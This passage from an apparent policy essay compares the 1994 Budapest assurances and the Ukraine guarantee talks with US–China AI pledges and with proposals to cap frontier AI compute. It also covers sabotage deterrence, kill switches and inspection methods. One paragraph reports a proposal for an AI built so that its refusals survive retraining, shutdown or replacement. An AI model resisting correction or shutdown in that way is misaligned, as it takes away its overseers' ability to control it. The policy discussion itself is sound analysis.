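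The communiqué has critics even without the veto. Public International Law and Policy Group's *The Istanbul Communique* (2024) argues that because the communiqué relied on consultations, military help was neither automatic nor certain, and contrasts this with Article 5 of the NATO treaty. But Article 5 doesn't make military help fully automatic either. It treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but leaves each to take "such action as it deems necessary". As Charap and Radchenko note, the communiqué described the guarantors' duties more precisely than Article 5 does. NATO's promise is credible mainly because its members train together and station troops on one another's soil.

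The intended guarantors had not agreed to these terms. At a NATO meeting on 24 March, Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, held up an early draft and asked which of the other leaders would sign it, and none spoke up. American officials warned the Ukrainians that the limits on their army amounted to unilateral disarmament. According to a former US official, Ukraine did not consult Washington about the communiqué until after the Istanbul meeting, although the communiqué would have obliged the United States to go to war with Russia if Russia invaded again. The chance that a guarantor would act, *q*, was already low, and Russia's clause would have reduced it to zero for a Russian attack.

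The talks faded in May. Putin has blamed Western pressure, especially from the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, who visited Kyiv on 9 April. Charap and Radchenko find no basis for the claim that the West forced Ukraine to withdraw. They give more weight to Western reluctance to give guarantees and to Ukraine's growing confidence after Russia's retreat from Kyiv. The discovery of Russian massacres at Bucha and Irpin also hardened Ukrainian opinion, though the negotiators kept working on the text afterwards.

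### The offers of 2025 and 2026

In June 2024 President Joe Biden signed a ten-year security agreement with Zelensky. It required the two countries to consult within 24 hours of a new Russian attack, but either could leave on six months' notice. Congress did not vote on the agreement. In March 2025, after a public quarrel with Zelensky, Donald Trump suspended arms deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week.

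Since August 2025 American officials have talked of guarantees modelled on NATO's Article 5. A US peace plan that leaked in November 2025 promised a "decisive coordinated military response" to a Russian invasion, but the guarantee would lapse if Ukraine fired a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg without cause. The Khaleej Times commentary *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026) describes an "Article Five-like" offer that Trump's envoys, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, made to Zelensky in Berlin in December 2025. Officials said the offer would go to the Senate. Zelensky said soon afterwards that the draft ran for 15 years and that he had asked for up to 50. In January 2026 he called the text ready to sign, but the two governments did not sign it.

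Kushner revived the idea on 19 November 2026, when he told European leaders in Berlin that Russia was "comfortable" with such guarantees. The next day Trump said he did not want to discuss them because "we got to get a deal first". Fakti.bg's *Kushner* reports that Kushner then said Trump would give a guarantee only through American constitutional procedures, and only if wider security arrangements "made it extremely unlikely that the guarantee would ever be triggered". The United States would first try to agree on those arrangements with Ukraine, the Europeans and Russia.

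The last condition may be reasonable, since a strong Ukrainian army, European troops and a monitored ceasefire would all make an attack less likely, and a guarantor may want them in place before it risks a war. But if Washington will commit itself only when it expects never to have to act, Russia has reason to doubt that it would act in a crisis. *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Kyiv had not seen any written commitment.

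Russia also has a say. Fakti.bg's *Kyiv Risks Being Left Without U.S. Guarantees* reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, has called Article 5-style guarantees unacceptable, which contradicts Kushner's account. ISW expects the American process to cause long delays and possibly leave Ukraine with no guarantee. If Russia must approve the arrangements before the guarantee exists, it has much the same veto it wanted in 2022, but at an earlier stage.

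European governments have been more specific about forces. In September 2025, 26 countries promised to contribute to a force for Ukraine after a ceasefire, some of them from outside Ukraine. On 6 January 2026, Britain and France signed a declaration of intent with Ukraine to send troops and set up military bases there. They and their partners also promised to make binding commitments to respond to another Russian attack, with measures that "may include" military force. Russia replied that it would treat foreign troops as legitimate targets.

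| | United States | Britain, France and their partners |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | An Article 5-style promise approved by Congress, with no signed text | A declaration of intent, with binding commitments to follow |
| Forces | No ground troops, but leadership of ceasefire monitoring under the January 2026 plan | A multinational force in Ukraine after a ceasefire |
| What would trigger it | Not yet defined | A new Russian attack, with each state choosing its response |

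On 2 December 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the United States would take part in guarantees after a lasting ceasefire or a peace agreement. UNN's *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* notes that he did not explain how the guarantees would work or what Washington would commit to.

### Permanent concessions and promises that lapse

Ukraine could not easily have rebuilt its arsenal once the warheads had gone, while Russia could break its promise in a day. Unlike the fuel deliveries, the assurances only began to matter after Ukraine had finished disarming, when it had nothing left to withhold. They also had to outlast the politicians who made them. By 2014 none of the four leaders who signed at Budapest was still in office. (Middle powers that gave up frontier AI of their own in return for a superpower's protection would have the same problem.)

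Approval by Congress would help, because a president would find a treaty or a law more embarrassing to ignore than a memorandum. But a promise modelled on Article 5 would still let a future president choose how to respond to an attack. Foreign troops stationed in Ukraine would commit their governments more firmly, because a Russian attack could kill some of them on the first day, but governments hesitate to send troops for the same reason.

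The surest protection is one that Ukraine holds itself. European leaders proposed in December 2025 that Ukraine keep a peacetime army of 800,000, nearly ten times the size Russia demanded in 2022. A large army is expensive and cannot match Russia's nuclear weapons, but it would remain after a change of government in Washington. Weapons and ammunition delivered in advance have a similar advantage over a promise to send them later.

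Ukraine's experience may influence whether other countries forgo nuclear weapons. The *Khaleej Times* commentary reports that Iranian hardliners have promoted a bill to leave the NPT since American and Israeli strikes began in February 2026, and argues that a settlement without guarantees for Ukraine would strengthen their case. Ukraine's experience may not generalize, however, since Kazakhstan gave up Soviet nuclear weapons in return for the same assurances and Russia has not invaded it.

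The immediate dispute is again about which step comes first. Russia insists that Ukraine hand over the rest of the Donbas region before a ceasefire and substantive peace talks, and Ukraine has refused. ISW warns that Ukrainian troops would have to abandon their main belt of fortifications there without any guarantee in place. Trump's government has told European and Ukrainian officials that it wants a peace agreement by early January 2027, before the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

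## What the United States and China have pledged on AI, 2024–2026

The United States and China have made promises to each other about AI without inspectors or a guarantor. These promises resemble the American and Soviet nuclear pledges of 1991, because each government made its own announcement and neither signed a treaty. But in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union also withdrew and destroyed weapons, and the AI pledges have required nothing similar. Washington and Beijing have agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and that officials should discuss AI and warn each other of incidents. According to the American account only, they have also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions. Unlike the proposals for limiting frontier AI, none of these promises restricts how capable an AI system either country may build.

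### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials would discuss AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House wrote in its summary that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government published the same commitment in nearly the same words in its own summary, but the two governments issued no joint text.

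The United States had already adopted a broader rule in 2022, when the Defense Department's Nuclear Posture Review committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China had made no comparable public promise, so the Lima statement was a bigger step for Beijing. But the statement covers only the decision, not the information behind it. If software wrongly reports an incoming attack and a leader has ten minutes to respond, a person still makes the decision, but bases it on the software's false report.

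The two governments had no regular forum for settling such questions. In July 2024 China had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

AI returned to the agenda alongside trade under Donald Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with a more pragmatic approach to AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists in US–China technology relations, is more cautious, referring to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation.

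In September American and Chinese economic officials discussed AI before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, and China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) calls them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic consultation mechanism. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on creating a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Holding the AI talks within trade negotiations ensures that senior officials attend, but it also means that any dispute over tariffs could disrupt the talks.

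The White House announced the results on 25 September, and China confirmed them the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, in which the two countries establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agree to set up a channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The Americans said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese said "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together, and they otherwise match almost word for word.

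The difference in names comes from Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial". He wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence" too, and the White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

More seriously, the White House gave no starting date for the channel. As InfoCom notes, it is also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share. "AI incident" could mean a system that escapes its developers' control, the theft of a model, or a cyberattack by criminals using software anyone can download. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents was far more specific. It required each country to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk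 of nuclear war.

In a speech that Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test their most advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He described the governments as still establishing the channel, almost seven weeks after they had announced it. If officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November, neither government appears to have published its results. The Korea Times had taken the date given by the United States to refer to the leaders' own meeting that month.

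The two armed forces also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could be more useful than the AI channel after an accident with an autonomous weapon, because military officers would have to explain the accident.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Bessent counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

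The Chinese account is much more general. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi called on the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside Bessent's version. Bessent described an agreement about military decisions, whereas the Chinese reports describe something Xi told Trump about AI as a whole. Xi had said much the same in Washington two months earlier, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

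| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Both leaders affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, 25–26 September 2026 | An "SI" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI" dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Both leaders agree that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi calls for AI to remain under human control |

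There is little evidence for the Shenzhen agreement, even from the American side. Bessent runs the Treasury, not the armed forces, and was answering questions on television. According to The Korea Times, Trump told NBC only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good. The White House does not appear to have published a readout containing Bessent's wording. Trump and Xi issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin the same day, but press accounts of it do not mention AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

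Xi may well have agreed in private, since governments often publish less than their leaders say. But the United States would find it hard to hold China to a promise it has never acknowledged.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. His first sentence covered "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of a single target. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An officer who orders an attack and then lets the drones find their own targets would satisfy the second version but not the first. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target. Bessent's first version would therefore be stricter than the directive, and he announced no change to it.

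On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including those in data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne describes as second-tier, and that Chinese firms had ordered few of them. He insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

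### Why outsiders cannot see who decides

Satellite photographs allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile silos without inspectors, but they cannot show the rule that determines when a command computer passes on an order. A system that waits for an officer's approval can use the same radars, cables and launchers as one that does not, and engineers might convert one into the other with a software update. A missile launch also looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered it.

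The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. By most accounts the designers considered leaving out the officers but decided against it. The Western public learnt of the system only in 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it after talking to Russians who knew about it. Some later accounts still describe it as fully automatic, and outsiders cannot be certain which accounts are right.

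Even a system that requires a person's approval may leave that person little real control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The Patriot had wrongly identified friendly aircraft as missiles, and the human crews had only moments to question it. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that they had been trained to trust the software. An observer who confirmed only that a soldier sat at each console would have learnt very little about who was in control.

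To check a promise of human control, an inspector would have to read the command software, confirm that it was the version in use, and watch how officers behaved under pressure. The inspector would also learn how to deceive or disable the system. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets is about as severe here as it could be, especially for nuclear command, which governments guard more closely than almost anything else.

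Governments could provide weaker evidence by publishing their rules, describing how they train officers or inviting foreign observers to exercises. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects might help a little if it included military systems. Defectors and leaks could reveal more, as Blair's sources did, but nobody can count on them.

### What would count as a breach

A country would break the Lima pledge if it built a system that could use nuclear weapons without a human decision. In the earlier inequality, *p*, the chance of discovery, is close to zero, so the threat of a penalty hardly matters. The gain, *g*, is probably small too, because leaders who automated a nuclear launch would give up a power they guard closely and could destroy their own country through a false alarm. The pledge is therefore quite likely to hold, but mainly because both governments already want humans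 to make that decision. The exception would be a government so afraid of a surprise attack on its leaders that it wanted retaliation to be automatic, a fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

The temptation is much stronger for conventional weapons. A drone that chooses its own targets can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, and a few operators can launch large numbers of them. Engineers might find target-recognition software in the wreckage, but they could not easily tell whether a person had approved the strike. An accused government could also reply that the strike was not a "major" action, a term the leaders are not known to have defined. The Shenzhen understanding has no known procedure for complaints, so an accusation would most likely lead to a public quarrel, perhaps followed by looser rules on the other side.

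A country would breach the incident channel by failing to report an accident. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Other countries might similarly detect an AI accident that spread through their computer networks, though investigators would still have to trace its source, but they might find no sign of an accident that stayed inside a laboratory.

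A channel can also fail when one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This broke no promise, and refusing a call about an AI incident might not break one either, because the published texts don't require either side to reply.

The dialogue is the easiest of these commitments to monitor because everybody can see if the meetings stop. China suspended talks in 2024 over an unrelated dispute and could do so again over Taiwan or chips.

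### Declarations by other governments and companies

Larger groups of countries have produced more detailed texts on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there, and published a revised version that November. States that endorse the declaration promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, test AI systems thoroughly and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. None of these texts is legally binding.

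| Text | Date | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The first American draft of the Political Declaration included human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised version left it out. China declined to endorse the Seoul text two months before Xi accepted the nuclear statement in Lima. China may have preferred an understanding between two great powers to a document that the United States and its allies had largely shaped. By 2026 neither country had endorsed the newest REAIM text, and their main commitments on military AI since then have been the ones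 they described to each other.

The Political Declaration gives endorsing states a common list of good practices, and its wording is more precise than anything from Shenzhen. But it has no inspectors, so those states would find it just as hard to establish whether a soldier had really made a decision.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle check what a company does, which nobody can do under the US–China pledges. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and no Chinese company signed it. It would reassure China only if Chinese officials saw the auditors' findings and believed them.

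### Cheap promises and their uses

Supporters of such pledges can point out that they require little and start officials talking. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), consultant George Chen argues that starting with something relatively easy can build trust. He was talking about farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chip controls, but his reasoning also applies to a modest first step on AI. An incident channel would be useful even if neither side trusted the other. Germany and Britain had no such channel in August 1940, when a navigational error helped start the bombing of cities.

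Critics can reply that both governments get credit for restraint without changing anything. Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as an achievement, but he named no weapon that the United States would give up. China had taken a similar position in 2018, when it told a United Nations meeting that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once launched and that could learn new behaviour on their own, so almost any real weapon would have been exempt. Promises like these can also make stricter ones harder to negotiate, because each government can claim to have dealt with the problem already.

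The criticism applies more to the statements on human control than to the channel. A government can endorse "human control" while automating nearly everything that leads up to the decision, but it is clear whether a telephone line works. Critics also fear that vague promises will lead one side to relax its precautions. There is little sign of that so far. The United States was tightening its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, which would make little sense if it expected Chinese promises to keep it safe.

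Trump and Xi are due to meet again on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit, which will be held at Trump's resort near Miami (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump has told Fox News that Xi will attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). In July, Patrick reported that Washington had stripped down the agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for that meeting (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026). The official themes include new technologies, deregulation and energy security (Mediafax, *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*, 2026). The leaders could make the incident channel more useful by giving it a starting date and a list of incidents to report. They also have tariff cuts to settle, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

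## Proposed limits on frontier AI and what would hold them

The American and Chinese pledges leave both countries free to build any AI system they can. Several researchers want governments to go further and limit *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The most detailed proposals would cap *training compute*, the amount of computation used to train a system. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. To keep a tempted government under the cap, some proposals rely on inspectors and others on reputation, the threat of sabotage or pressure from other countries.

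### Inspectors and a count of the chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would stop anyone from building *superintelligence* (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to do it safely, which might take decades. They write that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance that future AI will cause human extinction, and that governments don't tolerate risks anywhere near that high from other technologies. Anyone who thinks the risk is much smaller will think the treaty sacrifices far too much.

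The treaty measures training in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need permission for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run on site. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the upper limit, and by 2025 developers had trained some 30 models with more than 10²⁵. Countries could keep using models already trained above the limit.

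To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the hardware into a monitored building. New chips are fairly easy to follow because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only one company, ASML, builds the machines that TSMC uses. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, satellite images, informers and short-notice inspections.

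The time a hidden cluster would need to break the cap depends on its size, and the treaty's deadlines for registering chips follow from that:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The largest clusters could exceed the cap almost immediately, but they are also the easiest to detect. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can pick out the buildings and power lines. A cluster of 1,000 chips is harder to police, because satellites are much less reliable at that size and the cluster would have to be detected in under twelve days.

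Breaking the cap would not by itself produce superintelligence, however. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, would take 100,000 chips about twelve days and 1,000 chips more than three years. The breakout time therefore depends on how much training a dangerous system needs. Nobody knows how much that is, which is why Scher and colleagues chose a low cap.

The computation needed for a given level of ability is also falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it drops by a factor of three each year as programmers find better methods. After three years at that rate, a training run at the cap would achieve what now takes 27 times as much computation, which is in the range of those 30 larger models. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. This restriction is its weakest part, because a few people with a modest computer may be able to discover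 a new method. Scher and colleagues answer that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations.

Any member with credible evidence that a country had broken the rules could take "Protective Actions", starting with sanctions and escalating, as a last resort, to cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would then judge whether the action was justified. It would act only by consensus, so either power could block a ruling against itself, much as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can.

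A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters or making them permanently unusable. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be very unlikely to do this voluntarily. Scher and colleagues suggest, as an optional remedy, switches inside each country's data centres that would let the other country shut the centres down permanently.

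They do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and they sketch one possible path. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other of major training runs. They would accept a cap only after testing inspection methods together. The incident channel announced in September 2026 would fit early in this path, though the two governments are not publicly known to have agreed to exchange reports or warn each other of training runs.

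### A fixed term that relies on reputation

Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that members cannot shut down one another's computers. In this scenario, China and the NATO countries would sign a compute cap, and some states with weaker AI industries would stay outside. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke notes that a good reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, which is uncertain. If AI made a country rich and strong enough to manage without partners, a bad reputation would harm it less just as it became more tempted to cheat.

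The agreement would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which members could safely raise the cap. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke borrows this design from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before committing to cuts. Unlike the Convention, the AI agreement would impose limits from the first day and leave only the rules for relaxing them until later.

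Those rules would be hard to write. Finke describes one possible model, a safety test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A condition based on the private test would have let the members raise the cap too soon.

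The four-month notice period is meant to let a member leave the agreement before a country outside it catches up. Finke imagines that such a country has obtained enough chips to train a system at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a very large data centre takes twelve months, but builders have completed one frontier data centre in about four, so the notice period can be no longer than that. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites have longer notice periods.

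This reasoning deals with outsiders and does much less to protect members from one another. A country that leaves the agreement already has its data centres. When Japan gave two years' notice in 1934, the other naval powers had time to prepare. Four months would give a member time to plan a larger training run, but probably not to build the capacity for it. Scher and colleagues' longer notice would help only if the departing country gave up its chips.

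Finke also admits that companies expecting the cap to end could spend its last years preparing for a burst of development. Britain had prepared in much the same way for the end of the naval limits. A member that disliked the cap could refuse every proposed condition and wait out the five years, because an extension would need its consent.

### The threat to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang identify fear of attack as the main restraint. They dismiss a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt. Without verification, they argue, each country would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They expect any government that sees a rival approaching an AI monopoly to disable the rival's project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the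 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The attacks would escalate in steps. A government would begin by spying on the developers and might then secretly corrupt the training so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. A country could try to protect its chips in an underground data centre, but this would take three to five times as long to build, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

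On this view the United States and China already deter each other and need no treaty. In the earlier inequality, the threat raises *L* without relying on anyone's good faith. But a government would have to strike because of what it believed an AI program was about to become, whereas it can respond to a nuclear attack knowing that one has happened. Governments have not agreed on the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, so one could strike too early and start a war with a nuclear power over an ordinary commercial system, or might wait for certainty and act too late.

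Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that rivals could misunderstand each other. They want each power to announce which actions it would respond to and how, to keep data centres away from cities, and to admit observers so that rivals can tell dangerous projects from everyday services. AI inspectors might eventually examine a site and report only whether it complied. So even this alternative to a treaty works better with some verification. Scher and colleagues also rely on the threat of attack, but they would permit an attack only after milder measures, except in an emergency, and would require the attacker to explain the attack publicly.

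### Pressure from countries outside the race

Another proposal is for middle powers to form a coalition against superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. *Middle powers* are states that have economic and diplomatic weight but cannot match those two countries in frontier AI. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition and stop importing AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, all members would jointly impose the same penalties, rising from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves.

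The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The population condition is harder to meet, because the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have less than a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would need India or several other large countries.

Its members could exert real pressure, because the United States and China both depend on foreign suppliers for parts of the chip industry. Announcing the penalties in advance would also make it harder for a superpower to single out one small country for revenge. But many of these countries depend on the United States for their defence, and an embargo would hurt them at least as much as it hurt the United States. The military threat is hardly credible against a nuclear power. Even the plan's supporters think economic pressure might fail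 once a superpower believed that superintelligence was within reach and would make up for any temporary loss.

### Guarantees for states without frontier AI

None of these plans names an outside state that would promise to act if the United States or China broke a limit. The middle-power coalition comes closest, but its members would be defending themselves rather than guaranteeing a bargain between the two superpowers. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could place essential AI equipment in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if either superpower left the treaty. The host would hold something valuable from both sides, but it would need the courage to defy whichever one had left.

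Guarantees come up more often in a different bargain, in which a country gives up its own frontier AI and trusts a superpower to share the benefits. Under the MIRI treaty, other countries could get security and access to AI for permitted uses in return for joining. Only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at first, so smaller members would have to trust them both.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, advises middle powers against developing frontier AI because catching up with the United States would be so hard. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which could leave other countries economically and militarily dependent on Washington. It therefore wants these countries to secure access to American systems on the same commercial terms as US companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

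Forethought suggests several ways governments could deter others from refusing them access to AI. They could host secure data centres for AI companies or buy large stakes in them in return for guaranteed access. They could also adopt AI so widely that the companies would lose a lot of revenue by cutting them off. In its boldest suggestion, countries that make chips or chip-making equipment would keep supplying the United States as long as it shared its AI, and would sell to China if the United States stopped sharing. Forethought admits that few governments would now consider such a threat, but thinks this could change as they learn what powerful AI means for their security.

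The exchange would protect the allies only while the United States needed their chips, and once it had superintelligence, it might no longer need them. Ukraine had a similar problem after 1996, when it had no warheads left to withhold. Forethought proposes giving allies switches that could destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise. An ally with such a switch would no longer need to persuade a third party to act, but it is hard to see why the United States would agree to install one, or how the ally could be sure that it still worked.

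As a last protection, developers could build superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere in their affairs. To bind the United States fully, the refusal would have to survive attempts to retrain the system, switch it off, replace it or change the law. Forethought concedes that Washington would in effect have to permanently hand the AI military and political power, and that Americans might think this insane. Outsiders could not verify this by examining the software alone, because they would also have to judge whether the system could win against people trying to regain control.

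### What inspectors could check today

Two long studies from 2025 examined how governments might verify limits on AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They split the task into checking the computing that a country declares and making sure that it has no undeclared computing. They found six methods that could each provide separate evidence:

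| Method | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip has run | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but needs development |
| Sensors | Measure power use and other signs, while trusted computers repeat part of the work | Could fit existing chips, but needs development |
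| Programmes for whistleblowers | Let staff report violations safely | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Find hidden sites and check declarations | Partly in use, with uncertain results |

The methods that need little preparation depend on people, and a government can choose loyal staff or frighten them into silence. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. Their study also covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months. The MIRI treaty would require monitoring of clusters as small as 17 chips, so even if the methods fully succeeded at the scale the study covers, much of the treaty would remain unverified.

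Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made four pessimistic assumptions, among them that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss and that armed forces would use AI for secret work. Under these conditions, they judged that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then. (If training does spread across many small sites, rivals would also find it harder to sabotage.)

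The scheme they describe would let a country prove what it had done without showing its work to the other side:

1. Inspectors from both countries examine the data centre's hardware and monitor it against tampering.
2. While the computers run, the equipment produces *cryptographic commitments*, short codes that act as fingerprints of the data without revealing it.
3. The country later sends the original data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and secured together.
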